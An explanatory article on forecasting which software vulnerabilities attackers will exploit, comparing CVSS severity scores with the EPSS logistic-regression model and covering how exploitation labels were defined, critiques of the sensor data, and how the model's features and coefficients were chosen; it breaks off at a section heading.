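# Forecasting whether a software vulnerability will be exploited: logistic regression, its validation, and the comparison with severity ratings

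## Which software flaws to fix first: the problem and its terms

Exploit prediction uses public information to estimate how likely attackers are to use a particular software flaw within a set period. It is a branch of vulnerability management, the routine work of finding, ranking and repairing flaws in an organisation's computers. Many organisations rank flaws by severity, which measures how easy and how damaging an attack would be, but not how likely it is. The main public exploit prediction system began in 2019 as a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with sixteen inputs.

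### Vulnerabilities, records and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break its security, for example to read private data, run commands on someone else's machine or take a service offline. A publicly disclosed vulnerability normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a label such as CVE-2004-0230 on a list that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. People in the field also call the vulnerability itself "a CVE".

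When Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) gathered data for the logistic regression in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, the CVE list provided only an identifier, a short description and links to outside web pages for each vulnerability. They got severity scores and the names of affected products from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs and builds from the CVE list.

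A patch is a change to the software, usually from its maker, that removes the flaw. Installing it is the most common form of remediation, though an organisation can also switch off the affected feature or retire the product. After the maker releases a patch, each organisation still has to install it on its own machines, which stay open to attack until then.

An exploit is code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Proof-of-concept code shows that the flaw is real and can be triggered. Jacobs and colleagues collected theirs from Exploit DB, a public archive. Weaponised code is an exploit built into an attack toolkit, ready for use by an operator who need not understand the flaw. To find it, they looked at the modules of Metasploit and two similar toolkits. Exploitation in the wild means that somebody has tried the exploit on a real network. Failed attempts count too, because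 the sensors on those networks detect attempts, whether or not they succeed.

Public exploit code is a strong warning sign of exploitation, but most vulnerabilities with such code have no observed exploitation. In *Prioritization to Prediction*, the first of a series of reports by the research firm Cyentia and the vulnerability-management company Kenna Security, 23% of published vulnerabilities had exploit code and 2% had observed exploitation. The chance of exploitation was seven times higher where code existed. Those figures imply an exploitation rate of roughly 6% with code and a little under 1% without it.

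### What the CVSS base score measures

The usual severity rating is the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, owns the system. It is a US-based non-profit association of people who respond to computer break-ins. The current rules are in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of version 4.0. An analyst grades a vulnerability on characteristics that stay the same over time and across users, and a fixed calculation turns the grades into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10 critical.

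The characteristics fall into two groups. The exploitability metrics describe how hard the attack is:

- whether the attacker can strike across a network or must be at the machine
- whether built-in protections or special conditions stand in the way
- what access rights the attacker needs beforehand
- whether some other user has to do something, such as open a file

The impact metrics describe the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems. "Exploitability" is a grade for how easy the vulnerability is to exploit, although the word suggests likelihood. The analyst assumes an attacker who knows the vulnerability perfectly and has decided to use it, and does not consider whether such an attacker exists.

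Two invented cases in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1 illustrate this. In one, anybody on the network can send a simple request to a web server and get back the administrator's password. In the other, a person who already has an ordinary account on a machine can extract the same kind of password from its operating system. The first scores 7.5 and the second 7.8. The second scores higher because the local user can log in again as administrator and do anything, while the remote attacker may have nowhere to enter the password, so the analyst counts only the loss of a secret. The scores are defensible as a judgement of consequences, but they give little indication of which flaw attackers will exploit, and FIRST does not present them as a guide to that.

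FIRST revised the CVSS specification in 2019 to stress that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk", after hearing concerns that people were using it that way. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) makes the same point in a section heading. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page, which explains the scores to the database's users, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

CVSS can include information about attackers. Version 4.0 has a threat metric called Exploit Maturity, with separate values for a vulnerability that has only proof-of-concept code and for one under attack. The value "Attacked" also applies when a ready-made toolkit exists, even if no one has reported an attack. FIRST leaves each user to fill in this metric, and if the user doesn't, the calculation assumes the worst case. NVD supplies only base metrics, so a flaw under daily attack can have the same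 score as one that attackers have ignored. Missing information also raises scores. When a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving details, NVD rates it 10.0, according to an NVD page last updated in 2024.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Organisations have to prioritise because they cannot fix every vulnerability. MITRE published 25,068 in 2022 (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*). The total for 2025 was 48,150, and by mid-November 2026 that year's count had reached 100,222 according to the security firm VulnCheck, or 97,664 according to the tracking site CVE.ICU (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Both counts exceeded FIRST's median forecasts for 2026, which were 59,427 in February and about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). FIRST attributed the growth to changes in how people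 find and report flaws, including AI-assisted searching, and saw no broad decline in software quality.

It is less clear whether attacks are keeping pace. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady share of vulnerabilities, about 1.4%, so a list twice as long would include about twice as many exploited ones. FIRST found in its June update that vulnerabilities posing an immediate practical risk were growing more slowly than the total. Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). That is far fewer than VulnCheck's share would imply, so the answer evidently depends heavily on who is counting and what they count. The exploited share is small on any of these counts.

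Firms also have limited capacity to fix vulnerabilities. Jacobs and colleagues cite research by Kenna Security and Cyentia, published in 2022 in Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*, which used remediation data from 500 firms. The median firm fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, and a quarter of firms fixed less than 6.6%. Cyentia described the 15.5% as a slight improvement on the 10% in earlier volumes.

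Suppose a firm takes in N new vulnerabilities a month, counting only those in products it runs (a small part of the published total), and fixes 15.5% of its backlog B each month. The backlog stops growing when 0.155 × B = N, which means B is about 6.5 × N, or six and a half months' worth of new vulnerabilities. If N doubles, the firm must fix twice as many each month to hold the backlog at twice its old size. If its staff cannot do that, the backlog keeps growing.

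So the order of repair matters, perhaps more than the speed. Cyentia simulated both and concluded that a good ordering always beat extra capacity without one. But Cyentia measured exploitability using EPSS, the forecasting system that grew out of the 2019 regression. The simulation therefore shows how much a good ordering would help if those forecasts are right, but doesn't test whether they are.

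### How severity became the default

CVSS, which FIRST says was initially released in 2004, came first, was free, and covered every vendor's products. The base score was also the only part of CVSS that anyone distributed at scale. Far fewer organisations adopted the metrics that track attackers' behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, attribute this to the work involved, because each organisation had to gather its own intelligence and keep the values up to date.

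The payment-card industry then adopted CVSS in its data security standard, PCI DSS, in September 2007. Merchants that process cards had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or more. The medium band begins at 4.0, so the rule exempted only vulnerabilities rated low. It did not help merchants with many vulnerabilities decide which to fix first.

The US government took a similar approach to its own networks. A 2015 directive gave federal civilian agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems. Its 2019 replacement, *BOD 19-02*, issued by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cut this to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for high-severity flaws, both counted from the day a scan first detected the flaw. CISA took the severity ratings from CVSS. It later conceded in a note on the directive's web page that the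 base score alone is "insufficient to drive prioritization", but the deadlines stayed tied to the severity bands until June 2026, when, as ExecutiveGov reported, CISA revoked the directive and replaced it with one based on exposure and known exploitation.

Rules of this kind are defensible because an auditor can check them, they treat every organisation alike, and they need no data about attackers, who may change their habits. CISA also pointed out that it could not know each agency's circumstances, and told agencies to set their own priorities on top of the deadlines. The weakness of a severity threshold is the volume of work it creates, because it selects every flaw that could do serious harm, and most of those will never be attacked.

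### Efficiency, coverage and effort

Cyentia's first report proposed two measures for comparing one rule with another. Efficiency, which statisticians call precision, is the share of the vulnerabilities a rule selects that attackers exploited. Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of all exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selected. A third measure, effort, is the number of vulnerabilities the rule selects for fixing.

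An organisation might have 100 open vulnerabilities, 5 of which attackers will exploit in the coming period. The figures are invented, and the choice of rules is only for illustration.

| Rule | Effort | Exploited vulnerabilities caught | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 100 | 5 | 5% | 100% |
| Fix all with a base score of 7.0 or more | 40 | 4 | 10% | 80% |
| Fix the 10 with the highest forecast probability | 10 | 3 | 30% | 60% |

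Fixing everything gives perfect coverage, and its efficiency equals the base rate, the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Picking at random would give the same 5% efficiency on average, so a rule helps the defender choose only if its efficiency is higher than that. The severity rule meets this test and catches one more exploited flaw than the forecast does, but it requires 30 more repairs.

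Which rule is better depends on how many repairs the organisation can make. Suppose it can make 15. It cannot repair all 40 vulnerabilities that the severity rule selects, and if it picks 15 of them at random it will catch 1.5 exploited vulnerabilities on average, a coverage of 30%. With the forecast it catches 3 in its first ten repairs and has five repairs left. An organisation that can make 40 repairs would need to know how many exploited vulnerabilities are in the top 40 forecasts, which the table does not give. A fair comparison requires holding one of the three quantities fixed and comparing the other two.

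Coverage equals efficiency times effort, divided by the number of exploited vulnerabilities. For the forecast, this is 0.30 × 10 / 5 = 0.60. A rule's efficiency doesn't show what share of exploited vulnerabilities it misses unless its effort is also given. The three measures also count every exploited vulnerability equally, whether it is on a payment server or a test machine, so they show how well a rule finds attacks but not how much damage those attacks do.

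### Forecasting the event

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a published CVE in the wild. The first version covered the twelve months after publication, while later versions cover the next 30 days. FIRST hosts the group that develops EPSS, and the scores are free to use.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) is CISA's public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. In 2021, CISA created the list and set deadlines for federal agencies to fix the flaws on it, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

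A defender can look up a flaw's severity rating for free, and can wait for KEV to confirm that attackers have already exploited it. The question is what the defender gains by forecasting exploitation, and how much of that gain remains when the forecasts are compared with later attacks.

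## Defining the event and recording which flaws were exploited

A forecast needs an event that somebody can later check. "Exploited" is too vague, because it can mean that working attack code exists or that somebody has used it against a real network. The two meanings give very different lists of vulnerabilities and very different base rates.

### Exploit code or recorded attacks

Early models forecast the appearance of exploit code. In *Beyond Heuristics*, Bozorgi, Saul and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier on vulnerabilities disclosed between 1991 and 2007. They took their labels, the yes-or-no answers from which a model learns, from a public catalogue, the Open Source Vulnerability Database. A vulnerability counted as exploited if the catalogue listed an exploit as available (8,537 cases) or as rumoured or private (1,483 cases). This made 10,020 of the 13,765 labelled vulnerabilities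 (73%) positive, though the label required no evidence of an attack. The negative labels were also weak, because 3,209 of the 3,745 vulnerabilities labelled "not exploited" had an exploit status of "unknown".

Exploit code is a convenient target for forecasts because public archives collect and date it, and several later models used it as their target. It can also suit readers who want to know which flaws are becoming usable. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) forecasts whether anybody will develop a functional exploit, which must do more than trigger the flaw, the standard for proof-of-concept code. But a defender choosing what to fix this month wants to know which flaws will be used in attacks.

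Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, counted exploit code and attacks separately. They studied 5,865 CVEs mentioned on Twitter between February 2014 and January 2015. To find the attacks, they searched the descriptions of signatures from the security company Symantec. A signature is a pattern in a file or in network traffic that security software uses to recognise a particular attack. They found 77 of the CVEs (1.3%) in Symantec's descriptions, and exploit code for 387 (6.6%) in a public archive.

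They also repeated an earlier experiment in forecasting proof-of-concept code and could not reproduce its reported performance. Dumitraș (2015) attributed this to changes since 2007. People had begun posting exploit code on blogs and mailing lists instead of in central databases, and attackers were exploiting a smaller share of disclosed flaws.

The Symantec labels were also biased. Of the 77 exploited vulnerabilities, 41 were in Microsoft or Adobe products, and no other vendor accounted for more than 3%. Symantec sold no security product for Linux, so flaws in the Linux kernel were less likely to appear on its list. A model trained on such labels could underestimate the chance that Linux flaws are exploited, because Symantec had little reason to look for attacks on them. EPSS has the same problem to a lesser degree.

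### Twelve months from publication

For the 2019 regression, Jacobs and colleagues defined the event as a recorded attempt to exploit a vulnerability within twelve months of its publication as a CVE. Their data covered the 25,159 CVEs published between 1 June 2016 and 1 June 2018. Attackers tried to exploit 921 of them within the window, a base rate of 3.7%.

The labels came from four security companies: Proofpoint, Fortinet, AlienVault and GreyNoise. None of their data sets was public. Anyone could calculate a score from the finished formula because its inputs were publicly available, but refitting it required the companies' records.

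The data included only CVEs with a full twelve months of observation. If a vulnerability was published in May and no attack had appeared when the records ended in June, labeling it "not exploited" would be a guess, because eleven months of the window remained. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), a study of the data behind EPSS, allows a rough estimate of how many exploited vulnerabilities such guesses would mislabel. Among CVEs with any recorded exploitation, 40% had their first recorded attempt within a month of publication and 70% within a year. Stopping after one month would therefore mislabel 30 of every 70 vulnerabilities exploited within the year, or 43%. These errors can only undercount exploitation, because longer observation can change a "no" to a "yes" but never the reverse.

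Bozorgi and colleagues had faced the same problem and excluded all flaws disclosed after 2007, because many outcomes were still unsettled. However, their main labels did not use a common time window, so exploits had many more years to appear for a flaw from 1991 than for one from 2007.

Jacobs and colleagues chose twelve months partly for convenience, because it was the only window all the sources shared. They also cited repair records from almost 300 companies, in which the median vulnerability took 100 days to fix and firms had fixed 75% within 392 days, so most decisions about a flaw fell within its first year.

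The rule has two drawbacks. The newest usable vulnerability is always at least a year old, which is a long time if attackers' habits change. The rule also counts a flaw that attackers first use in its second year as "not exploited", because the label covers only the first twelve months. According to the Cyentia Institute's figures, about 30% of all vulnerabilities with recorded exploitation were first exploited in their second year.

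### Thirty days from today

In 2020 FIRST set up a working group of practitioners and researchers to develop EPSS. Its members told the developers that a first-year probability of exploitation was not very practical, because most decisions concern the next round of patching. Version 2, released in February 2022, therefore forecast exploitation in the 30 days after scoring, and later versions have kept that window.

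The new definition changed the start of the forecast window as well as its length. The 2019 window opened once, when a CVE was published, whereas a new window now opens every day for every published CVE, however old. Most exploitation activity involves older flaws. Cyentia Institute examined 8.6 million records, each marking one CVE with exploitation activity on one day. Only 6% concerned vulnerabilities less than a year old, while 38% concerned vulnerabilities published more than ten years earlier. A forecast limited to the first twelve months after a flaw's publication would be no use to a defender with a ten-year-old server.

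Exploitation also stops and starts. In a typical month, between 30% and 40% of the CVEs with earlier recorded activity show no activity, and about a quarter had shown none for over a year when Cyentia Institute took its count. The same vulnerability can be labeled "yes" for March and "no" for April, so the developers need to know the day of each attempt. They reduce all the reports to one yes-or-no value per CVE per day, which lets them label each CVE for any time window.

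Because EPSS needs to know when exploitation happened, it doesn't use KEV as its set of labels. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that a KEV entry records when CISA added a flaw to the list, and that the exploitation always happened before then. The developers instead treat the listing as one more piece of information about a vulnerability and look at what happens afterwards. Attackers might lose interest as defenders patch, or the publicity might attract more of them.

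No fixed factor converts a 30-day probability of exploitation into a twelve-month one. If a group of vulnerabilities had a 2% chance of exploitation in each 30-day period, and the periods were independent, the chance of at least one attempt over twelve periods would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. If attackers targeted only the same 2% of the group every month, the yearly figure would stay at 2%. Most of the activity in any month involves CVEs that the sensors have recorded before, so the yearly probability for a typical group is probably well below what independence would give.

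### What counts as a recorded attempt

By the third version, the labels covered July 2016 to December 2022. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million observations, each pairing a CVE with a date, from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet attacks. Attackers had targeted 12,243 of the 192,035 published CVEs, or 6.4%, during that period.

Most of the equipment behind these figures consists of intrusion detection systems and honeypots. An intrusion detection system monitors traffic entering a real network and raises an alert when some of it matches a signature. A honeypot is a decoy machine set up to attract attacks. Fortinet alone manages tens of thousands of intrusion detection and prevention devices.

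F5 Labs, the research arm of a networking company, joined as a data partner while version 3 was in use. A partner firm, Efflux, runs passive sensors around the world that log whatever traffic reaches them. F5 Labs compares the web requests in those logs with fairly simple signatures, each tied to a CVE. The developers use the matches as labels to train the model, but not to calculate the daily scores.

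Besides failed attempts, the labels include attempts against targets that do not have the flaw. This rule is sensible for sensors, since a honeypot may not run the vulnerable product, but it also means that "exploited" covers many indiscriminate attempts.

F5 Labs says its raw logs contain a good deal of benign scanning. Jacobs and colleagues could not separate researchers' activity from criminals' and had no reliable way to measure the researchers' share. They believed it was not significant, based on their own experience and conversations with the data providers.

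A vulnerability can be labelled as exploited even if few organisations are attacked. Across more than 100,000 organisations, Cyentia Institute found that half of all exploited CVEs reached no more than about one in 4,600. Only 4.5% reached more than one in ten. A single alert on one contributor's network makes the label "yes" for that day, so the forecast estimates the chance of an alert anywhere among the sensors, not the chance that a particular firm will be attacked.

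The base rate depends heavily on these definitions:

| Data set | What counts as "yes" | Vulnerabilities | Positive | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bozorgi and colleagues | Exploit available, rumoured or private | 13,765 | 10,020 | 73% |
| Sabottke and colleagues | Public exploit code | 5,865 | 387 | 6.6% |
| Sabottke and colleagues | Named in a Symantec signature | 5,865 | 77 | 1.3% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, first version | Attempt within 12 months of publication | 25,159 | 921 | 3.7% |
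| Jacobs and colleagues, third version | Attempt at any time, July 2016 to December 2022 | 192,035 | 12,243 | 6.4% |
| FIRST | Attempt in October 2023, CVEs with a CVSS version 3 score only | 139,473 | 3,852 | 2.8% |

The 6.4% covers the whole period, so it is not the base rate for a 30-day forecast. Comparing a 30-day score with it will make too many vulnerabilities look below average.

By 2024 Cisco, F5, Efflux and Cyentia were also contributing to the label set. In *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025), Empirical Security, which now maintains the model, announced a larger change. The labels now include malware activity and endpoint detections, which are alerts from software on individual computers rather than from sensors on the network. With these additions, the developers were recording exploitation of about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month.

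*EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security's 2026 announcement of version 5, lists improvements to the modelling, the calibration and the data on exploit code, but no new source of labels. It states that a random guess would score about 0.025 on the company's performance measure. A random guess normally scores the base rate on measures of this type, which would imply that about 8,000 of the 318,000 vulnerabilities then published had been exploited. That is a third fewer than the monthly figure for 2025, and the company does not explain the difference.

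### Spring's criticism

In June 2022 Jonathan Spring, a member of the EPSS working group since it began, published a critique of version 2 through CERT/CC (2022), a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. EPSS then described its output as the probability that a vulnerability "will be exploited in the wild". Spring called this wording misleading and wrong, and spelled out what he believed the event to be:

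- the vulnerability has a CVE identifier and a CVSS version 3 rating in NVD
- an intrusion detection signature fires on an attempt to exploit it over a network
- the network belongs to a contributor to AlienVault or Fortinet that has their sensors and shares its data
- this happens within the 30-day window

This method records an attack when a sensor in a contributor's network detects a signature for the flaw. Spring added that only about 10% of CVEs had such a signature, so the method could not have recorded any attack on the other 90%.

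The 10% figure is less of a problem if vendors write signatures for the flaws that attackers use, and a rough check suggests that they often do. If signatures covered 10% of the 192,035 CVEs in the third version's data, they would cover about 19,000. The sensors recorded attempts against 12,243, nearly two thirds of that number. The two figures do not describe exactly the same sensors, but a share that high is hard to explain unless vendors concentrate on flaws they expect to see attacked. This also supports Spring's point that the label partly depends on what a vendor decided was worth detecting.

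Spring argued that those decisions depend on who the vendor's customers are. Coverage of the flaws an organisation cares about is probably much better than random if it resembles those customers, but could be worse than random if it does not. He guessed that the typical contributor was a mid-sized commercial business in North America, with English-speaking staff, mail servers, databases and Microsoft computers. He had to guess because the companies, for good security reasons, do not disclose where their sensors are. He advised against using EPSS to protect operational technology, the computers that run machinery in factories, hospitals and infrastructure.

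He also objected that the project called itself open but was open only in a narrow sense. Anyone could join the meetings and ask questions, but only a handful of people had access to the data and code. The group had no formal oversight of the model, and the scores could disappear if a couple of key contributors withdrew.

### The developers' replies

The developers concede much of the point about sensors. They write in their 2023 paper that the devices can detect only what somebody has programmed them to detect, are geared towards attacks over a network, and usually sit at the public edge of an organisation. The sensors are therefore less suited to spotting attacks on industrial controllers, medical devices, cars or household gadgets, or attacks that begin with access to the machine itself. For example, the developers note that a network sensor is unlikely ever to find evidence of attacks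 on a flaw in the remote keyless entry of certain cars. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the data nonetheless plausibly represent mass exploitation, the high-volume attacks that reach public-facing machines everywhere.

The 2019 paper describes a related problem with common web flaws such as cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a page that other people view. Vendors usually detect such attacks with one signature for the whole class. The alert shows that somebody tried cross-site scripting but not which CVE they targeted, so no individual vulnerability is recorded as exploited.

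FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, first published on 10 June 2022, days after Spring's post, defines the event more carefully, describing EPSS as the probability of *observing* an exploitation attempt. It also answers the complaint about unseen attacks by explaining that a sensor network can detect attacks on a vulnerability, but detecting none does not prove that none happened. The daily score therefore does not use the partners' recent sightings. When the developers tried using past exploitation as an input, it was such a strong predictor that every vulnerability without a recorded attack received a low score, including those that the sensors could not detect.

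Without that input, the score depends on how closely a vulnerability resembles others that attackers have used. A flaw with no signature can still score highly if it has public exploit code and allows remote control of a popular product. This addresses the problem in scoring but not in the training data, where an unseen attack is still labelled "no" and the model still learns from that label. If the sensors miss a whole class of product, a vulnerability in that class will score lower because it resembles others labelled "no".

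FIRST also gives a commercial reason. If scores changed with the partners' latest sightings, they would reveal data that the partners sell, and the partners would have less reason to share it. Agreements with the partners also prevent FIRST from publishing the labels. FIRST cites the complexity of the infrastructure as its reason for not publishing the model and code, and says that greater transparency is a goal but accurate free scores take priority.

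Later versions have addressed some of Spring's objections. More companies supply labels, and endpoint detections can in principle catch attacks that never cross a monitored network. Empirical Security has promised long-term support, which makes the project less likely to end suddenly but leaves it dependent on one company. The data remain closed, and neither of the company's announcements includes the share of CVEs the sensors can now detect.

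### The arithmetic of missed exploitation

Missed attacks lower a model's forecasts. If the sensors detect a share *s* of the exploited vulnerabilities of some type, and the true chance of exploitation is *p*, the recorded rate is *s* × *p*. A model that fits the records perfectly will forecast *s* × *p* instead of *p*.

Two hypothetical vulnerabilities illustrate the consequences. Attackers are twice as likely to exploit the one in an industrial controller as the one in a web server.

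| Vulnerability | True chance | Forecast if sensors see 50% of both | Forecast if sensors see 80% of server and 10% of controller attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Industrial controller | 20% | 10% | 2% |

With even coverage, both forecasts are half what they should be, but the controller still ranks first, so a team that only fixes the top of the list is unaffected. A team that uses the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate expected losses, will underestimate by a factor of two, but could correct for this if it knew *s*.

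Uneven coverage is worse because it can reverse the ranking. The controller is twice as likely to be exploited as the server, but the sensors are eight times as likely to detect an attack on the server, so the controller appears only a quarter as likely to be exploited. The order reverses whenever the gap in detection is larger than the gap in true probability. Applying the same correction to every score cannot restore the correct order.

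The real value of *s* is unknown, but misses on this scale are plausible. When Cyentia Institute made its comparison, KEV, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, had 1,117 entries. The EPSS partners had at some time recorded attempts against 705 of them, or 63%, and had missed the other 412. KEV is a selective list, so 63% is not an estimate of *s* for vulnerabilities in general. The misses also appear to be uneven, as Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* notes that low-scoring KEV vulnerabilities are more likely to require local access.

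Testing the model against the same sensors' records cannot reveal exploitation that the sensors missed. Suppose there are 1,000 controller vulnerabilities like the one in the table, and the model gives each a 2% chance of being exploited. If attackers exploit 200 but the sensors record only 20, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated, even though 180 exploited vulnerabilities are counted as unexploited. Finding those 180 requires evidence from other sources, which is why Spring urged organisations to count the misses and false alarms in their own environments before relying on the scores.

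## Choosing features and fitting the logistic regression

Jacobs and colleagues had a yes-or-no label for each of the 25,159 vulnerabilities, so they could fit a forecasting model. They had already built one from boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision rules, but that model was closed. They chose logistic regression for EPSS because they wanted a model that outsiders could run and understand.

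In their conference slides, Jacobs and colleagues aimed for a model that would fit in a spreadsheet, need only a few public and objective inputs, and still perform better than existing methods. They also wanted to trace any change in a score to a particular feature, because security staff, IT staff and business managers would all have to act on the scores. Because the formula was portable, a firm could also use it to score a flaw that had no CVE identifier yet. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out this advantage after later versions had lost it.

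### From percentage points to log odds

The simplest model would add or subtract percentage points for each feature. In the 2019 data, attackers exploited 0.8% of Apple's vulnerabilities and about 3.8% of everyone else's, so such a model would subtract about 3 points for Apple. If a vulnerability's other features put it at 1%, the result would be −2%, which is not a probability. Enough features that add points would push the total past 100%.

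Logistic regression avoids this by adding up its features on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Log odds can take any value, however large or small, so no sum of features can produce an impossible result. The model for a vulnerability with features x₁ to xₖ is

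z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where z is the log odds of exploitation. Most of the features equal 1 if the vulnerability has some property and 0 if it does not. Each β is a coefficient, the amount that the feature adds to the log odds, and β₀ is the intercept, the log odds when every feature is zero. Since z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the odds are e^z, and solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

How much a fixed step in log odds changes the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises a vulnerability's probability of exploitation from 1% to 7%, from 50% to 88%, or from 90% to 98.5%.

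### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes in the data most probable. Suppose attackers exploited only the first of three vulnerabilities. If one set of coefficients gives the three exploitation probabilities of 30%, 2% and 10%, the probability of the observed outcomes is 0.30 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.26. If another set gives 60%, 3% and 20%, the probability is 0.60 × 0.97 × 0.80, or about 0.47. The second set fits better, although its forecasts for the two unexploited vulnerabilities are worse.

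With thousands of vulnerabilities the product becomes too small to handle, so software adds up logarithms instead. If yᵢ is 1 for an exploited vulnerability and 0 for any other, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

When the only feature is a yes-or-no one, the answer has a simple form, which Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, derive from a two-by-two table. The published percentages for weaponised code imply these counts:

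| | Not exploited | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| No weaponised code | 24,060 | 816 |
| Weaponised code | 178 | 105 |

The odds of exploitation are 105/178 with weaponised code and 816/24,060 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 17.4, and the coefficient is its natural logarithm, 2.86. With several features, the coefficients can't be calculated this way, so the software has to search for the values that maximise the likelihood.

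At the maximum, the fitted probabilities for the vulnerabilities with any given yes-or-no feature add up to the number of them that attackers exploited. For example, the model's average probability for Microsoft vulnerabilities matches the share that attackers exploited in the data used to fit it, though the model can still be wrong about individual ones.

### From 3,587 candidate features to 53

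Much of the raw data was text. Jacobs and colleagues retrieved the web pages that each CVE record links to and ran a program called Rapid Automatic Keyword Extraction, which picks out common phrases of several words. They then went through the phrases by hand, discarding some and merging others that meant the same thing. For example, "SQLi" and "SQL injection" became one tag, as did "buffer overflow" and "buffer overrun". This produced 191 tags, of which 166 occurred in the sample. They had also tried the usual method of treating a text as an unordered collection of words, but found it less effective.

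The other candidates were the names of affected vendors, 45 variables about the references in the CVE record, and two indicators for proof-of-concept and weaponised code. The CVSS score was not among them, so the forecast does not use the severity rating it was later compared with.

Three filters reduced the list:

| Category | Raw count | After removing separated features | After the 1% rule | After expert review |
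|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 166 | 111 | 46 | 35 |
| Vendors | 3,374 | 171 | 16 | 15 |
| References | 45 | 28 | 16 | 1 |
| Weaponised code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof-of-concept code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3,587 | 312 | 80 | 53 |

The first filter removed every feature that never occurred with an exploited vulnerability, because maximum likelihood cannot give such a feature a finite coefficient. It eliminated about 95% of the vendors.

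A hypothetical vendor has 40 vulnerabilities, none of them exploited. If the model gives each one a 1% probability of exploitation, the chance that none is exploited is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. At 0.1% it is 96%, and at 0.01% it is 99.6%. The fit always improves as the coefficient becomes more negative, so the search never reaches a maximum. In the two-by-two table, one cell is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Statisticians call this separation, or more strictly quasi-complete separation, because the feature determines the outcome for only some of the cases. In complete separation, the outcome of every case is determined.

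Some software prints a coefficient even when the data are separated. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi complete separation in logistic regression* runs the same eight rows of data through several packages. SAS printed a coefficient of 4.5 for the separated feature, and R printed 15.3 with a standard error of 27,363. Both coefficients are only the values at which the programs stopped searching.

A perfect record may also be luck. If the invented vendor's flaws had the average exploitation rate of 3.7%, the chance of seeing none exploited among 40 would still be 22%. Dropping the feature avoids an infinite coefficient but, UCLA warns, biases the estimates for the remaining features. Šinkovec and colleagues instead recommend Firth's correction, a small adjustment to the likelihood that keeps every coefficient finite. For a two-by-two table, it amounts to adding 0.5 to each cell. With this correction,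 the invented vendor would get a coefficient of about −1.1, which lowers the odds of exploitation by two thirds. Jacobs and colleagues still had good reason to drop such features, because they had thousands of vendors to consider and wanted a model that could run in a spreadsheet.

The second filter removed any feature found in fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities (about 250). This makes the coefficients more stable, but it discards rare features even if they strongly predict exploitation. It eliminated 155 of the 171 remaining vendors, all of which had at least one exploited vulnerability. Weaponised code, one of the strongest predictors in the final model, narrowly met the threshold with 283 cases.

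In the third filter, experts removed features that might reflect quirks in the data, such as cross-site scripting and other common web flaws that sensors usually detect as a class rather than as individual vulnerabilities. Removing these features stops the model from learning that cross-site scripting is safe, but the vulnerabilities stay in the data, labelled "not exploited". Many presumably carry the general tag "web", which the experts kept, so some of the attacks missing from the labels probably lower that tag's coefficient instead. The review was also not entirely consistent, since the slides give SQL injection as an example of a removed feature but still include it in their chart of the 53 that were kept.

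### The elastic net and the choice of sixteen

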